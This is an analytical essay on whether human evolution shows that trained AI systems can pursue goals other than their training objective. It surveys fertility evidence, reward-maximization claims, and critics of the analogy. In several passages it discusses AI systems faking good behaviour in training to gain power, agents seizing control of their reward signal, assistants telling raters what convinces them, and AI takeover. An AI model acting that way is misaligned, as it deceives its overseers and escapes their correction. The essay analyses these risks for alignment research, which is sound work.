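Sperm donation is the most extreme case. dynomight's *Indirect lessons from human alignment* mentions a Dutch man who donated so often that he may have 1,000 biological children, about 500 times as many as a father of two. Almost nothing else a man can do raises his fitness as much, and donating takes little time or money. Yet few men show any interest. Cannell points to those who do, including some who donated for little or no pay and some who committed serious crimes to father more children. TekhneMakre agrees that such men probably count as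 pursuing fitness, but says there are very few of them.

Men do not compete fiercely to become sperm donors, which is good evidence that they do not care only about fitness. However, it is easy to overestimate how many descendants men in general give up by not donating. The number of women who want donated sperm is limited, so if every man tried to become a donor, the average man would gain almost no descendants.

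Sotala's simpler explanation is that selection never favoured using sperm banks because none existed while humans were evolving. He sees no need to suppose that anything in the brain went wrong. That is true, and defenders of the analogy would agree. But a person who pursued fitness as a goal and knew what sperm banks do could work out that they serve that goal, without needing an inherited taste for them.

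Modern contraception was not the first way people limited their families, which complicates its use as a test of divergence. Cannell says that people have used something like condoms for at least 5,000 years, and Sotala notes that some hunter-gatherers limit their families by infanticide, which can require no more than withholding care. In Sotala's view, contraception therefore did not suddenly separate sex from having descendants. A commenter objects that infanticide is a very bad substitute, because the mother has already gone through the danger and physical strain of pregnancy. Modern contraception prevents the pregnancy itself, which makes small families far easier to choose.

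Birth rates have fallen from an average of almost five children per woman in 1950 to 2.2 now, according to bne IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026). United Nations figures show a drop from 3.31 in 1990 to 2.25 in the 2024 edition. Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) reports that 131 of the 237 countries and areas that the UN tracks, with about 68 percent of the world's people, have fewer than 2.1 births per woman, roughly the number that keeps a population steady without migration. The lowest rates are no longer confined to rich countries. Qazinform gives 0.87 for Thailand, 1.01 for Colombia and 1.51 for Mexico in 2025.

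*Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) presents Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's work as showing that global fertility is now below the replacement rate. Their own claim is more cautious. They calculate a rate of at most 2.19 for 2026, against a replacement rate of about 2.20, and they acknowledge measurement error, according to Qazinform. The UN's figure for that year is 2.23.

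These averages are weaker evidence about individuals than they seem. Selection depends on how well variants reproduce relative to one another, so if every woman in a country had exactly one child, no variant there would become more common relative to the others, however fast the population shrank. Showing that people do badly by the standard of fitness requires comparing what they do with what they could have done. The couples Symons described, who knew they could raise large families and chose not to, are therefore better evidence than a national birth rate.

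The number of children a person had strongly predicted their number of later descendants in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012). The study followed about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants, across four generations. It tested the one serious defence of small families as a way to maximize fitness, which is that parents with two children can spend more on each, and if those children do well enough, the family might have more descendants after several generations than one that started with six. Small families did improve their descendants' social and economic position, especially when the family was already well off, but they did not lead to greater reproductive success later on.

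So the people in this cohort who had few children did not, on the whole, end up with more descendants in later generations. The evidence comes from one wealthy country over about a century, compares families that differed in many ways, and cannot rule out a benefit that appears only after a plague or a famine. But anyone who argues that small modern families maximize fitness now has to show that such a benefit exists.

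Sotala offers another interpretation of low fertility. He thinks evolution gave people a way of weighing children against other things, which leads foragers to want small families and farmers to want large ones. Following a suggestion by the economist Robin Hanson, he thinks wealth may be returning people to forager habits. This may explain people's choices, but it does not show that those choices still serve fitness. Foragers who left too few surviving children to replace themselves died out, whereas the same weighing in Thailand today leads to 0.87 births per woman.

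### What people want

Outcomes are only indirect evidence of motive. Nate Soares addresses motive directly in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a calculating module that does everything the enjoyment did for your ancestors' reproduction, but better. The offer also corrects for any loss of attractiveness to mates. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept at once, but Soares would refuse.

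He also asks whether parents would feel that almost everything of value had been lost if their children moved from biological bodies to silicon. The point about molecules weakens this example, because children who kept their parents' traits in silicon might still count as carrying on the line. The offer about scenery does not have that weakness. Both are thought experiments, and people can be wrong about what they would do.

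People's actual choices also suggest that they want children rather than genetic fitness. Some people go to great effort and expense to adopt, and they love children who carry none of their rare genetic variants. When a couple want two children and stop after having them, they have satisfied their wish in a way that they could not have satisfied a wish for fitness, because a third child would have raised their fitness further.

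However, accounts that mention only sex and condoms leave out people's strong wish for children. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22 percent of people neither had nor wanted children, which means 78 percent had or wanted them. dynomight notes that people freeze eggs, go through difficult fertility treatment and in some cases choose among embryos by their genes. Soares accepts that people care about their children very much, and claims only that they regularly trade fitness off against other things. He also thinks a similar mixture of goals in an AI would be disastrous, but he treats that as a separate and more controversial claim.

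In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre suggests that selection instilled the desire for status unusually well. He observes that people in every culture learn what counts as high status and work for it, sometimes for decades, in careers that did not exist in the ancestral environment. They may seek money, technical skill or a reputation on an internet forum where nobody sees anyone's face. He contrasts this with male sexual preferences, which respond to visible features that once correlated with fertility, so a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile does not find her less attractive.

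In a later comment, Tyre corrected readers' impression that he thought evolution had succeeded. He says selection did not make fitness humans' sole aim, but he no longer believes one popular explanation of why. That explanation holds that genes can attach desire only to things close to the senses, such as sweetness, and not to an idea as abstract as fitness. But status is also abstract, and people pursue it with their full intelligence.

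Tyre himself raises the risk of defining the target to fit the result, since people may use the word "status" for whichever parts of ancestral rank-seeking happened to carry over into modern life. One commenter observes that grooming is a mark of status in some primates, and that learning this produced no desire to be groomed. Another suggests that the brain builds the desire for status from a simpler reward, which people feel when someone they admire thinks well of them. If that is right, the method works for some social goals but could not have worked for fitness.

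Even if Tyre is right, status was not what evolution selected for. Selection kept the desire for status because, on average, people who gained it left more descendants. That desire, which now drives people through long years of education and work, is a goal other than fitness, and the evidence from the Swedish families suggests that the two can conflict. Whether status should count as a success for selection alongside its failure with fitness matters more for estimates of how often goals diverge than for whether they can diverge.

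dynomight extends Tyre's idea to seven goals that psychologists have linked to reproduction, and scores how strongly modern people still pursue each one. Status gets 10 out of 10, meeting bodily needs 9.5, parenting 7 and friendship and family ties 6, with an average of 8.2. dynomight made these numbers up and says so, so they are a way of stating an impression. The impression is reasonable: people have largely kept the smaller goals. What failed was the way those goals added up to fitness, since none of them would lead a man to a sperm bank.

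### Which divergence the argument needs

| Difference in | Evidence that humans diverged | Evidence that they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | People adopt, stop at two children and ignore sperm donation; Soares would refuse a trade that raises fitness | Most people have or want children; a few men do seek as many as possible; people still value many things that selection favoured |
| Individual outcome | Many people knowingly have fewer children than they could; small Swedish families did not gain descendants later | Individuals fall short in every species; few men could gain much from donation |
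| Species outcome | Fertility is close to replacement worldwide and below it in most countries; the population will probably peak this century | 8.2 billion people, more than 10,000 times the number in a typical great ape species |

The existence proof depends on a divergence in motive, which is also the kind of divergence that the objections weaken least. Cannell says that if "humans" means individual people, it is true but uninteresting that they don't mentally optimize for fitness. Sotala denies that fitness was ever the target, but he does not claim that people pursue it.

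The proof depends on what is normal in people, because selection shapes a design that many people share. A single person who knowingly forgoes descendants would not be enough, since that person's indifference to fitness could come from an injury or a rare mutation. The rarity of men like the Dutch donor therefore supports the proof better than any one childless person could.

A modest form of the claim about individual outcomes also holds up, since many people in modern societies leave fewer descendants than they easily could. The claim that humans as a species have failed by evolution's standard does not hold up at present and relies on a forecast.

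Cannell thinks the outcome for the species is the one that matters for AI, because a large population can do well even when most of its members pursue something else. He makes an exception for the case where the first very capable AI system takes over the world by itself, since there would be no population to average over. He compares this to one medieval person gaining control of the world by magic, and estimates a 50 to 90 percent chance that such a world would still do reasonably well by the standard of genetic fitness. He thinks this leaves a high risk of disaster, but that such a takeover is unlikely.

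## Who held that a trained system must acquire its training objective

Selection shaped humans for genetic fitness and they want other things, so they refute the strict claim. How much that refutation is worth depends on whether anyone believed the claim. People can commit themselves to it in different degrees, and what they wrote falls into four grades:

- must: every system comes to pursue its training objective (the strict claim)
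- must in the limit: a system comes to pursue its training objective if the training goes on long enough or the system becomes capable enough
- usually: a system tends to end up pursuing roughly its training objective (the default claim)
- unstated: a plan works only if the system pursues its training objective, but the planner never says so

### The accusation

Yudkowsky says he wrote *AGI Ruin* to contradict "various false things that various different people seem to believe", but he doesn't say who these people are. In item 16, he uses human evolution to argue against "naive alignment proposals" without naming any proposal or anyone who made one. He comes closest to describing such a person a little earlier, when he speaks as an imaginary optimist who thinks of machine learning as a genie and of the loss function as a wish in plain English, which comes true given enough computing power.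 The passage is satire, so it is evidence of what Yudkowsky thought people believed, not of what they wrote. Elsewhere in the list he names Facebook AI Research, but for having leaders who disdain talk of safety, which doesn't require any view about what training instils.

Item 10 suggests that names might be missing because the people in question never wrote down a plan that could be quoted. Yudkowsky complains there about naive proposals from people who never describe what training they would do, or what output they would align by doing it. That may well be true, but it makes the accusation hard to check, because people who silently made the assumption would leave the same written record as people who never made it.

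### The denial

Zack Davis gave the other side's reply in *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a fictional dialogue between Doomimir, a pessimist, and Simplicia, an optimist. When Doomimir brings up human evolution, Simplicia complains that she has been hearing this analogy for fifteen years. He says that it disproves the "naïve mirroring expectation", the belief that training on a reward produces a system that pursues that reward. Simplicia agrees that this belief is "a really dumb idea" and hopes he can dissuade anyone who holds it.

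Doomimir then argues that if she is relying on the mirroring expectation, perhaps without realizing it, humans are a counterexample. If she isn't, he can't see what justifies her including "We train for X and get X" in a plan for making AI safe.

Simplicia answers that it depends on what X is and how one trains. She accepts that someone who presses a reward button whenever an AI does something good, expecting it to learn to be good, will be disappointed. The AI might come to value the button presses, or anything that regularly accompanied them. But she thinks engineers can predict which of these a particular kind of training will produce and choose their training accordingly, though she admits she has no complete theory of how to do this.

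Her favourite example is a network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic, in which sums wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. When they looked inside the network, they found that it had learned an algorithm for modular addition. Doomimir partly agrees. He guesses that the shortest program that gives right answers for all inputs up to a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) would also be right for larger inputs. In his view, this is a fact about those particular training examples, test examples and method of searching for programs. It doesn't follow that a system trained on human approval will want what the people who chose the examples hoped it would want.

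Doomimir also mentions farmers who bred from the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop and got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive. Simplicia thinks this should surprise only a breeder who hasn't considered what the selection rewards, since bullying is a simple way for a hen to lay more eggs than the others. She makes the same argument about humans, saying that an alien who watched our ancestors could have predicted that people with advanced technology would care about sex, sugar and fun.

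She adds that developers have far more control than evolution offered. Selection depended only on how common each gene variant became, not on which behaviours made it common, whereas developers can check a network against billions of examples of the output they want. She thinks it reasonable to guess that the simplest function that predicts the next word of a web page really is a next-word predictor, in which case training produced what it was meant to produce. Doomimir replies that developers then trained these models further with rewards, and that a system optimized to seem good to people will naturally seem good to them.

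Simplicia's answer escapes the dilemma, because a prediction based on how a training method behaves doesn't need the mirroring expectation. But the answer supports only predictions that someone has done the research to back up. Researchers had looked inside the network that learned modular addition, and nobody in the dialogue has comparable evidence that a chatbot wants to be honest.

The dialogue shows that one can argue for optimism without the strict claim, but it can't show that real optimists reject that claim, because Davis invented both characters. One reader who shares Doomimir's general outlook found the portrayal of him a bit unfair, but useful for seeing how such arguments come across.

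An experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) supports Simplicia's point that the method matters. Joe Carlsmith describes it in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. Each day, simple agents chose between taking 1 point for themselves and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Agents trained by basic policy gradients, a method that makes rewarded actions more likely, learned to take the point. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, gave mixed results. Of the five Q-learning agents whose results Carlsmith reprints, three learned to take the point and two gave the 10 points almost 90 percent of the time.

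Carlsmith thinks the averages explain this. An agent that has been giving receives about 10 points a day from its earlier giving, while an agent that has been taking receives 1. Giving can therefore keep the higher average, even though taking always adds a point to the day's total. Someone who knew only the rule for awarding points could not have predicted which habit an agent would acquire.

### Reward as the purpose of an agent

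Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, is a likely place to find people who held the strict claim, because its textbooks often describe agents as maximizing reward. Alex Turner collected some of these passages in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The best known comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's introductory textbook, which describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". A survey he quotes says the agent's job is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes some long-run measure of reinforcement. Turner counts Sutton and Barto among those who expect very capable agents to seek reward.

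The textbook sentence supports a weaker claim. It describes the problem a learning method has to solve, and a method could solve it by producing a table that matches situations to actions and has no goals. Writers in this field also use "agent" for both the learning method and the policy it produces, so a statement that the agent maximizes reward may refer to either.

Sutton's reward hypothesis, which dates from 2004, sounds closer to the strict claim. As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) quotes it, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be well thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. But this runs in the opposite direction:

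reward hypothesis: for every goal G, there is a reward R such that pursuing G amounts to maximizing R

strict claim for rewards: for every reward R, training on R produces a system whose goal is to maximize R

A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, just as every English sentence can be written in Morse code though not every series of taps is an English sentence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out what goals must be like for Sutton's idea to hold, without confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to one restriction, which is that rewards can't express the goals of someone who finds certain options impossible to compare, or certain values impossible to measure on a common scale. It also says that Sutton offered the hypothesis as a way of organizing thought about goals. The debate is about what rewards can express, and neither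 side needs an opinion about what training instils.

In 2021, Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup proposed that reward is enough. According to *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), their hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment. This wording doesn't imply that the agent wants reward, just as a biologist could say that a swallow's wings serve the spread of its genes without supposing that the swallow wants to spread them. The four researchers may still have believed something stronger.

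*Scalar reward is not enough* objects that intelligent beings have to balance conflicting objectives, and recommends training with several rewards at once. It also considers whether an agent trained on one overall reward might develop several internal rewards from it. Such an agent would pursue something other than its training score, so critics within the field were already discussing a kind of divergence.

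The best evidence that anyone in the field held a strong version of this view is Turner's account of his own former belief. He quotes Steve Byrnes, who wrote that even experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if agents planned to maximize their future reward. Turner thinks many of them mean it, and says he believed it himself despite having done his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. He doesn't say whether he thought trained agents had to seek reward or only that they would.

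### Designed to maximize, or trained

The strict claim is far more plausible when programmers write an objective into a system than when they use it only to train the system. A route planner that compares every road and picks the fastest pursues short journeys by construction. A network trained on the records of past journeys might have learned to prefer motorways. People who say that an AI will pursue whatever goals its makers give it may be thinking of either kind of system. That is nearly a truism about the planner, but it is a prediction about the network, and human evolution bears only on the prediction because nobody wrote fitness into the human brain.

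AIXI is the purest example of a designed maximizer, an idealized agent that by definition picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward and kill everyone in the process. He denies that we can learn much about neural networks from this, because he knows of no practical training method that approaches AIXI as it improves.

Many warnings about reward-seeking AI describe systems designed to seek reward, or leave unclear whether the systems were designed to seek it or learned to through training. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies agents that interfere with the process that rewards them. It cites a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner delivered "reward" to rats through an electrode in the brain. People can see how such interference would bring more reward, and the paper finds no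 principled reason why an advanced system "designed to maximize reward" could not see it too. This claim is about what such a system could do, and the word "designed" leaves open whether training alone would produce one.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) comes closer to a general claim. Bostrom writes that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal, and that such systems have an inherent tendency to take over the signal as they become more intelligent. "Typically" and "tendency" fit the claim that a trained system acquires its training objective by default better than the claim that it must.

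*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives the fullest argument that a learning agent will pursue its reward. The agent it describes has to infer from its rewards what it is supposed to achieve. Suppose a gardener rates the garden's tidiness each evening by typing a number from 0 to 10, which the agent receives as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that the goal is a tidy garden and the hypothesis that the goal is a high number. Both predict the same rewards, so by Bayes' rule further evenings don't change their relative probability. If the agent starts out thinking the first is nine times as likely as the second, it will still think so after a thousand evenings.

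An agent could break the tie by typing a 10 while the garden was a mess. The reward would still arrive, which would favour the second hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues say that if the agent concludes that the goal was the sending of the reward, "no observation can refute that". The agent would then have an incentive to take control of whatever sends the reward.

Cohen and colleagues claim this only of an advanced agent, "given a few assumptions", and not of every trained system. One assumption, as listed in Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any winnable game. Writing for a general audience in The Decoder, they concluded that deploying a "sufficiently advanced" reinforcement learning agent would "likely" mean the end of humanity. Their view belongs in the second grade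 because it is limited to "sufficiently advanced" agents, and "likely" makes it weaker than a claim about what must happen.

The analogy with human evolution probably doesn't remove the worry Cohen raises. Hear This Idea's podcast interview with him, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, discusses whether it does. The agent in Cohen's paper treats its rewards as evidence about what it should pursue. Humans never treated their number of descendants that way, so they are not an example of such an agent failing to seek its reward. They do show that optimization can produce planners of another kind, and Cohen's argument applies to a trained network only if training makes the network enough like the agent in the paper.

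Yudkowsky does not commit to the view that a trained AI will seek reward. In item 16 of *AGI Ruin*, he denies that training reliably instils the training objective. In item 18, he says that an AI that strongly optimized for its reward signal would kill its operators, "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal".

### Turner's case against reward as a goal

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. For someone eating pizza, that would mean preferring the brain's reward without the meal to the meal without the reward. He doesn't expect ordinary training to produce agents whose main goal is to get reward.

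His reason is that a reward strengthens whatever in the network led to the rewarded action. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens steps such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button if the robot wasn't thinking about the button at the time. The robot may later learn exactly what the button does, but by then it has a habit of caring about rubbish. It also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it care about buttons and neglect rubbish. Turner thinks most people avoid hard drugs for a similar reason.

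Turner argues that human evolution shows that "optimizes X" does not in general follow from "selected for X". He is answering the obvious objection that training keeps whichever agents collect the most reward, so it should end up with agents that want reward. This is the most defensible form of the argument from human evolution, and Turner uses it against people who expect a catastrophe from reward-seeking AI. He also points out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is always the only red object, much as in the maze with red doors, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

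That last argument works only if the reward and the task coincide. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 training sessions, the person with the button can't see the rubbish behind the sofa. In those sessions, a robot that wants a clean room will spend time there without earning any reward for it. A robot that works out what will earn a press will skip the sofa, finish sooner and score higher, so those sessions push the network toward seeking presses. The push grows with the number of mistakes in the reward and with how well the robot can predict them. Turner's essay gives good reasons to doubt that reward-seeking is inevitable, but it doesn't show that it is unlikely in capable systems with imperfect supervisors.

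A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to certain methods, including policy gradients. By December 2025 he had also given up his argument that an agent would form other values before it learned what reward was, as people come to care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about rewards before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training alone will not produce it.

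He proposed a test that could prove him wrong. A trained system would have to choose more reward over completing the task in more than 70 percent of clear choices between the two, across varied tasks, without anyone having taught or told it to maximize reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Cheating on a task alone wouldn't count, since a system may cheat to look successful.

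Another post from December 2025, *two notions of a goal*, distinguishes two meanings of the word "goal". A goal can be a state that an agent steers toward, or a measure of success that shapes how the agent learns. An agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, but people keep learning as they act, which makes the two meanings easy to confuse in their case. The post describes evolution as unhelpful for explaining the difference. People are born with few target states, such as suckling, and acquire most of the others from feedback during their lives.

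### If the optimization never stopped

Reinforcement learning does have theorems about the limit. Value iteration, one of the oldest methods, keeps an estimate of how much future reward each situation offers, and updates every estimate again and again:

V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the estimate for situation s, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a there, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose an agent stands at one end of a row of four squares. It can leave at once for a reward of 10, or walk to the far end and leave there on its fourth move for a reward of 100. With γ at 0.9 and every estimate starting at zero, the first round of updates gives the last square a value of 100. The second round gives the square before it 90, and the third gives the one before that 81. In the fourth round, the value of walking from the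 agent's own square becomes 72.9, which is more than 10, so the agent changes its plan and walks.

With enough rounds, the method will find the best policy however far away the reward is. Turner's example is a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An agent trained to convergence would have to cross the world to take it. Real systems don't meet the conditions of such theorems. A robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and a person can go through life without trying cocaine. The theorem also concerns only the reward that the policy collects. It proves nothing about the motive of the policy, which in this example is a list of four squares and a direction for each.

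In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines freezing technology at its present level and letting evolution act on people for a vastly longer time, then asks what sort of people would come to dominate. They might value genetic fitness for its own sake, or something very closely tied to it, such as having as many children as possible. Or they might have some unrelated long-term goal and maximize their fitness because this would give that goal more power in the future.

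All of these people would leave a great many descendants, but only those who value fitness for its own sake would have acquired evolution's objective. Carlsmith has no firm view about which would win, but he finds it plausible that ideological groups with long time horizons would end up dominating. He observes that many of the groups that have come closest to maximizing their reproduction seem to be like this. If he is right, unlimited selection could produce people who maximize their fitness without valuing it for its own sake.

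He also lists weaknesses in the comparison with training. Besides the familiar point that evolution selects genomes, not brains, he notes that culture also changes human populations and that people have no equivalent of an AI's chance to escape its training.

The human record so far can't settle a claim about what optimization produces in the limit. People did not understand selection until recently, as Carlsmith notes, so any tendency to pursue fitness deliberately has had little time to spread. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, about seven generations ago. Suppose one percent of people then had an inherited tendency of this kind, and it gave them five percent more children than other people. In the simplest model, about 1.4 percent of people would have it today. If it had doubled their number of children, more than half would. Nobody knows whether any such tendency exists,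 so the fact that most people don't pursue fitness now is weak evidence about what they would want after another thousand generations.

This protects the limit version from refutation but also makes it less useful. Developers have to stop training at some point, and unless a theory specifies how much optimization is enough, it gives no reason to think that a particular system has had enough.

### The step that a plan leaves out

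One can look for an unstated assumption by denying it and checking whether the plan still works. Suppose a company rewards its assistant whenever human raters judge an answer honest, and therefore expects honest answers to questions that no rater can check. An assistant that learned to say whatever raters find convincing would have earned almost the same rewards. The company's conclusion follows if an assistant acquires the objective it is trained on and that objective is honesty. Without those assumptions, the company needs other evidence, such as tests on questions whose answers it knows but its raters don't.

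Someone can reject the strict claim when asked and still rely on it in a plan like this, which is presumably what Doomimir means by holding an assumption without realizing it. The 2025 paper *Take Goodhart Seriously* calls a similar assumption about models' behaviour common. Safety researchers may have made it too. Turner advises them to stop looking for objectives that would be safe for an AI to maximize, because he doesn't expect training to produce a system that maximizes its objective. That advice is reasonable for anyone who thought finding the right objective would be enough. A researcher who wants a better reward only because it will shape the network better doesn't need the assumption.

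None of these writers states that every trained system must come to pursue its training objective. If Yudkowsky meant item 16 as a reply to people who held that view, he was answering almost nobody on record. Some writers do defend the limit version and the default claim, but the human case refutes neither, since selection on humans has not reached any limit and "usually" allows for exceptions. The human case is most useful against plans that depend on the strict claim without mentioning it, because it shows that the planner needs to give a reason why the system would acquire its training objective. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe on the grounds that AI systems trained on reward will want reward must also give such a reason.

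## The objection that possibility carries no probability

Nearly everyone who argues about the human case accepts that a trained system can end up with a goal other than its training objective. But someone deciding whether to fund safety research or ban more capable systems also needs to know how likely that is, and a single instance can't show this. A critic who puts the chance of disaster at five percent already accepts that disaster is possible, so a proof of possibility gives them no reason to raise that estimate to 50 or 95 percent.

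### What the critics accept

The philosopher William MacAskill raised this objection in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks the comparison with evolution gives a layperson the gist of how AI training works and shows that "you don't automatically get what you trained for" in conditions unlike those of training. But he calls it a bad guide to the difficulty of alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

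MacAskill does call the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI enormously important, and has put the existential risk from AI at between 1 and 10 percent, depending on what one counts. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Their estimate requires an argument that disaster is very likely, and MacAskill denies that evolution provides one. He summarizes their book as arguing that humans' invention of birth control and calorie-free sweeteners, neither of which serves fitness, was unpredictable, and that a superintelligence's goals will be similarly unpredictable and misaligned. The human case justifies that conclusion only if AI training resembles evolution in the ways that matter.

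The early-2026 post *the evolution argument sucks* accepts only that divergent goals are possible, although its author agrees to some extent with the conclusion people usually draw from the analogy. It also rejects the fallback that evolution helps explain the danger even if it is poor evidence of it. The post argues that unless the likeness is close enough to prove the stronger conclusion, listeners come away believing they understand AI when they don't. That seems too strict, because an example can teach people that a rule has exceptions, which is all MacAskill thinks this one is good for.

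Sotala accepts only a weak form of the argument, in which a system's behaviour may shift by some unknown amount when conditions change. One reader replied that this was all the argument ever needed, because abstract drives leave the choice of action to reasoning. People have always feared death and disease, but for most of history they could do little except endure illness or blame the gods. Once they understood how diseases worked, the same fears led them to eradicate smallpox. Sotala answered that people in the distant past would have understood the eradication and, if told of a magic that destroyed diseases forever, might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. He thinks people would generally be happy with an AI whose drives carried over to new conditions in that way.

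That exchange is about how far goals diverge, which the existence proof also leaves open. A system whose goals differ slightly from its training objective might be harmless.

Quintin Pope's 2023 criticism accepts the facts more fully than any of these but gives them less weight. Although he calls the mismatch between human values and genetic fitness near-total, he holds that it provides no evidence about AI, because he thinks he knows what caused it and that no sensible developer would reproduce that cause. He imagines a car company whose cars sometimes explode. An investigation finds that insane clowns run the company and fit landmines in place of hubcaps. Other manufacturers can then ignore its accident record, even if their own cars might catch fire for other reasons. Pope concludes that if people understand why humans diverged, and AI training lacks that cause, they should not cite evolution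 even as an illustration. That reasoning is sound, but someone less sure than Pope about the cause should still give the human case some weight.

### Cases in which selection gave people what they wanted

One good outcome would prove that success is possible, just as human evolution proves that divergence is. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because breeders and developers both choose what to select for. He imagines people breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction, and thinks the humans they bred would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. He finds it plausible that, if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it would fail only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

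Nobody has tried this with humans, but people have been breeding dogs for at least ten thousand years. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, and seeing human faces strongly raises their oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. Farmers have also bred cattle and sheep to tolerate handling. Critics can also cite the network that learned an exact algorithm for modular addition, and Tyre's observation that people still pursue status in settings their ancestors never encountered.

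These examples support different conclusions. The arithmetic network shows that training can instil a precise procedure, but the network has no inner goal. Status-seeking shows that selection can instil a fairly abstract desire, although that desire was a means to fitness. Dogs are the best example because their affection for people seems to be a real motive, and the one their breeders wanted. But no dog can plan years ahead or rebuild the world to suit itself. A superintelligent dog might replace its owner with one designed to play with it all day. Its affection would have carried over to new conditions without benefiting humans.

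Defenders of the evolution analogy reply with cases where breeding went wrong. Yudkowsky has long cited experiments by the biologist Michael Wade, who kept flour beetles in separate colonies in the 1970s and repeatedly founded new colonies from the smallest ones. The colonies became smaller, but the adults were eating eggs and larvae, when one might have expected them just to lay fewer eggs. The hens in Davis's dialogue are similar. Farmers bred from the best individual layers and got hens that bullied others.

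In both cases, however, the animals scored well. Wade selected for small colonies and got them, and the hens did lay more eggs than their neighbours. The problem was that the score rewarded harmful behaviour, which is different from an inner goal diverging from the training objective. These cases therefore add nothing to the existence proof. They do make the history of breeding less reassuring, because developers can also choose a score that can be met in a harmful way they haven't thought of. A farmer can start scoring whole coops instead of single hens, but only after noticing the bullying.

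Duncan Sabien, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, thinks the main problem is that developers correct only the faults their tests can detect. He compares this to the evolution of tigers, which are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Selection hid them from deer but left them conspicuous to any animal with better colour vision. His example from deliberate breeding is pugs and bulldogs, whose breeders got the faces they wanted but also breathing problems. He also thinks breeders have an easier task than developers, because they start from an animal whose nature is largely fixed. Davis replied that developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, whereas nobody could breed a dog to speak English as well as a language model does.

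Counting these successes and failures wouldn't produce a rate, because people remembered each one for suiting a point, and nobody has drawn a random sample of things that selection produced. But given the successes, anyone who treats the human case as typical needs to give a reason.

### Differences between selection and training

Critics also argue that the human case is too unlike AI training to tell us much about it. For example, evolution selects genomes, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network itself. According to *the evolution argument sucks*, developers who wanted to copy evolution's method would have to choose a network's general layout and learning rules, then leave it to pick up its values unsupervised. The post agrees that this would probably fail to produce an AI that does what people want, but notes that nobody is trying it.

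Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference and draw a pessimistic lesson from it in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

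*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the genome's smaller store of information helped make humans honest. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and genes had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. It was simpler to build people who really were good friends, at least some of the time. Gradient descent has room for enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so it could produce the appearance of friendship without the motive. The book concedes that gradient descent still somewhat favors simple solutions, but describes this bias as much weaker than natural selection's.

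This reply shows that a difference from evolution needn't be reassuring. It also makes the human case a poorer guide, because a difference large enough to change what happens to friendship could also change what happens to other goals. A network with more capacity can hold the goal its developers intended, as the critics say, or an elaborate substitute, and its size doesn't determine which one it learns.

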